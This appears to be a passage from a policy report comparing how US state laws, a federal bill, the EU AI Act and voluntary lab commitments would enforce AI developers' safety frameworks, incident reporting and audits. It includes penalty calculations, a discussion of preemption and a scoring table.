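Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model until outside testers have finished testing it. A rival is about to launch, so the developer deletes the promise on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday with the testing half done.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Joint Commitment, the developer would face only criticism. The FTC would have a weak case, because the developer changed its promise before acting and could point to the new text. In 2004, the FTC objected when Gateway Learning loosened its privacy policy and applied the change to data it had already collected, arguing that this was unfair to customers who had relied on the old version. Safety promises have no obvious equivalent, since customers don't hand anything over in reliance on them.

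The three state laws and the federal bill would make the developer publish the change, which is a real drawback for the developer if journalists and employees read it, but they wouldn't stop the release. The federal bill gives the developer 30 days after making a change to justify it, so the explanation could arrive four weeks after the model. An auditor who later examined the developer's compliance couldn't check the promise because it would no longer be there.

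The bill's main protection against large developers deleting commitments from their frameworks is that officials would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. A developer couldn't delete a commitment to outside testing before release if the regulations required that testing, but it could if they only required the framework to address the subject.

The biggest developers would face additional checks. Their licensed assessor would have to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that its earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would then have seven days to say how it would respond, and the assessor another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment at any time. This is much quicker than an annual audit, but the model would remain available for up to three weeks before officials had the full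 exchange.

The penalties have the same gap as the duty to make corrections. The government could fine a very large developer for not hiring an assessor, for refusing access or for missing a deadline. But a developer with inadequate safeguards could answer every letter on time and carry on, unless an emergency order or new regulations stopped it.

The EU's Act constrains this developer most, because the company doesn't control the text that sets the underlying duty. Whatever its framework promises, the company has to assess and mitigate serious risks, and the Commission can decide that half-finished testing wasn't enough. Signatories to the code must also send the AI Office unredacted updates to their frameworks. But "assess and mitigate" is vague, so the developer might well succeed in arguing that its testing was enough.

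### Fines compared with revenue

The American penalties are fixed sums, while the EU's grows with the company's revenue. The difference is small for a developer just over the $500 million threshold and very large for Google, whose parent, Alphabet, had just over $400 billion in revenue in 2025.

| Maximum penalty | As a share of $500 million | As a share of $20 billion | As a share of $400 billion |
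|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation ($1 million) | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.00025% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation ($3 million) | 0.6% | 0.015% | 0.00075% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days ($30 million) | 6% | 0.15% | 0.0075% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days ($300 million) | 60% | 1.5% | 0.075% |
| EU AI Act | About 3% | 3% | 3% |

Alphabet earns $1 million in about 80 seconds. A fixed penalty also weighs most heavily on the smallest company it covers, even though these laws exempt small companies to avoid burdening them.

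As in the earlier two-developer game, a penalty deters only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a test that its framework promises and releasing a model two weeks early. This time, it skips the test while leaving the promise in its framework.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer that gained $50 million from a violation would therefore keep $49 million even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. The Attorney General would need to prove 50 separate violations to cancel the gain, and the statute doesn't count each day as a new violation.

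If a court treated the breach as continuing for the 60 days until the test was finished, the maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act would be $60 million. That would deter the developer only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 83%.

The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so about an 8% chance of being fined that much would be enough. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of $60 million instead, the EU's rule would need the same 83% chance of a fine as the federal bill.

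The $50 million advantage is hypothetical, and a larger one would make all of these fines look weaker. The calculation also omits consequences that executives may fear more than a fine. Under the federal bill, a court could order the developer to comply, which a company can't treat as a business expense, and anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. A public lawsuit by a state might also frighten large customers, whatever the size of the fine. SB 53's penalty may therefore have some effect, though probably not because of the money.

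### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. A case would normally begin with a request for information, which the Commission doesn't have to announce, so a few months without public announcements wouldn't show whether it was actively supervising developers.

California's law has been in force longer, and the first public dispute over it came within weeks of it taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and it didn't think this one could.

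The accusation isn't known to have led to a penalty, but it illustrates what this kind of statute can and can't do. The Midas Project could make its case only because the law had made OpenAI's framework binding on the company. But OpenAI had written the disputed sentence, and the obvious way to avoid another accusation is to rewrite it.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous summaries of the incident reports it receives, so nobody outside government can yet say how many developers have filed reports or whether anyone has followed up.

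The FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, which an official confirmed in September, is the broadest known federal inquiry. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, so it may learn things that the signatories of the Joint Commitment never agreed to reveal. It would still need to prove deception or some other breach of the laws it enforces, none of which requires a safety framework.

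The most forceful action of 2026, the June export-control directive against Anthropic, used none of the seven instruments. According to CSIS, it blocked non-US citizens from using two models, Mythos and Fable. No fine under SB 53 could have had as much effect. But an export-control directive is a crude way to regulate safety, because its purpose is to keep technology from foreigners, not to make it safe.

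The FRONTIER Act would replace improvised measures like this with a set procedure, at least when the reason was an imminent catastrophe. A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. Courts generally couldn't review the order until it became final. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't get around it by training a copy.

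If officials restricted a model on the same ground by any other route, the developer could ignore them and sue. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders but also remove the only strong power the government has used so far. It is arguable whether the June directive would count as such a restriction, because the government cited national security.

### The dispute over state laws

Federal preemption could change this comparison more than any fine, because it would determine which of the American laws remain in force. Early proposals were much broader. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

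An executive order or a letter can't cancel a state law by itself, but it can still have an effect. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

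In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress does have that authority, so both sides care most about how a statute is worded.

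Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the June 2026 draft's three-year freeze on state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft in July, is narrower, but its preemption clause has no end date. The act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk.

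The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as the clause's targets. The clause itself doesn't name them, and its word "new" might cover any duty that federal law doesn't already impose, or only duties that states create after the bill passes. Under the second interpretation, those three laws would survive. The summary isn't law, though a court might consult it.

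The timing is a bigger problem than the wording. The bill gives no separate start date for preemption, so the ban on state duties would presumably apply at once, while the federal duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor wouldn't begin for a year. If the clause overrides SB 53, a large developer could go most of that year without a legal duty to follow any safety framework.

On either reading, the clause would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, or states' own purchasing. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas, so that part of SB 53 would probably remain in force too.

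State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for the federal penalties. But a lawsuit by the US Attorney General would block or suspend a state's case over the same violations, and the state could proceed only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. The bill doesn't stop a federal administration that dislikes enforcement from suing first and agreeing to a small penalty.

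#### Letting stricter state laws survive

Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would turn the clause into "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

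The change addresses a complaint by Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner, that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". States could again try stricter rules, as Illinois did with audits.

Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one standard that companies can follow in every state, which a floor wouldn't provide. Keith reports that Schruers told the December panel, where Fiefia also spoke, that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general.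 The association counted 131 that passed in 2025 alone, so three similar laws that cover a handful of frontier developers can't account for much of the estimate.

A floor would also need somebody to decide which law is more protective, and the answer is often mixed. California allows 15 days for an incident report and the federal bill allows 72 hours, so the state rule is weaker on that point. But of the hypothetical developers compared earlier, only California's framework duty would cover the software company, and only the federal one would cover the start-up. If courts compared whole laws, either result would leave someone less protected. Comparing them clause by clause and company by company would be fairer, but it would take years of lawsuits.

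None of this was close to becoming law in 2026. The bill went to two committees in July, and Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### The scores

The clause score can compare all seven instruments on three requirements: following a safety framework, reporting serious incidents to an authority, and having an outsider examine the developer's safety practices. The Joint Commitment doesn't call for a framework as such, and its nearest equivalent is the promise to set up internal controls.

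The scores are for a developer large enough to face the heavier duties. They count only powers in the instrument itself, so they exclude subpoenas and the FTC's powers. An instrument with no clause on a subject gets four zeros for that subject. Duties that are law but haven't taken effect get full marks for obligation, while duties in a bill get none.

Each cell lists obligation, precision, outside checking and sanction, in that order.

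| Instrument | Safety framework | Incident reports | Outside audit | Sum (out of 24) | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315, Illinois | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 23 | 1 |
| EU AI Act with its code | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 19 | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act, as a bill | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 0 |
| SB 53, California | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 13 | 0 |
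| RAISE Act, New York | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Joint Commitment | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 0 |

No framework duty scores 2 for precision, because every text leaves much of the content to the developer or to later regulations. For incident reports, the EU loses a point because the Act only requires them "without undue delay", and the exact deadlines are in the voluntary code. The FRONTIER Act loses a point because it doesn't define "loss of control".

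The EU's audit score is a compromise between the Act, which doesn't require outside evaluation, and the code, which does, with exceptions. Obligation scores 1 because signatories have promised outside evaluation. Sanction scores 1 because a signatory that breaks this promise can no longer rely fully on the code as evidence, which is a consequence but not a fine.

Ranked by total score, Illinois comes first, followed by the EU, the federal bill, California and New York (tied), and the two voluntary texts (tied). Ranked by lowest individual score, Illinois and the EU tie at 1, and the rest get 0.

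The sum ranks a bill above two enacted laws, which is hard to accept because the bill's 16 points are for powers that nobody has. If Congress passed it unchanged, its total would rise to 22 and its weakest-link score to 1. The weakest-link rule works better for the bill, but it scores SB 53 no higher than the Joint Commitment, just because California has no audit requirement. Without the audit column, California and New York would score 1 under this rule, like Illinois and the EU, while the voluntary texts would still score 0.

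#### Results that depend on judgement

The top two could swap places. Given the earlier doubts about redacted reports and missing audit standards, a strict scorer could give Illinois 1 for outside checking on all three requirements and 1 for the precision of its audit clause, lowering its total to 19. Counting the exact incident-report deadlines for companies that have signed the EU's code would raise the EU to 20.

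The tie under the weakest-link rule could change just as easily. A reader who doesn't count losing the benefit of the code as a real consequence would give the EU's audit requirement 0 for sanction, and Illinois alone would rank first.

Counting the Attorney General's subpoenas would raise SB 53's score from 13 to 15, which wouldn't change its rank because the FRONTIER Act has 16. But both of California's requirements would then count as enforceable. A requirement counts as enforceable if it scores 2 on every criterion, with precision exempted. In the scores above, all three of Illinois's requirements and two of the EU's meet that test, but neither of California's does.

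The gap between the state laws and the voluntary texts depends much less on how they are scored. Anthropic's policy provides for regular public reports on risk, and a generous scorer could count these as a promise to report incidents, which would raise the policy's score to 9. SB 53 would still score higher, even if it lost a point or two for vague wording. The voluntary texts get no points for sanction under any reading, and no plausible change to the other scores would make up for that.

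The score also doesn't reflect the size of a penalty. California's $1 million and the EU's 3% of turnover both earn a 2, though for the developer with $20 billion in revenue the EU penalty is 600 times larger. A scorer who cared mostly about deterrence would have good reason to rank the EU first. So would one who cared mostly about which rules were in force, because none of the duties that earned Illinois 23 points had taken effect by December 2026.
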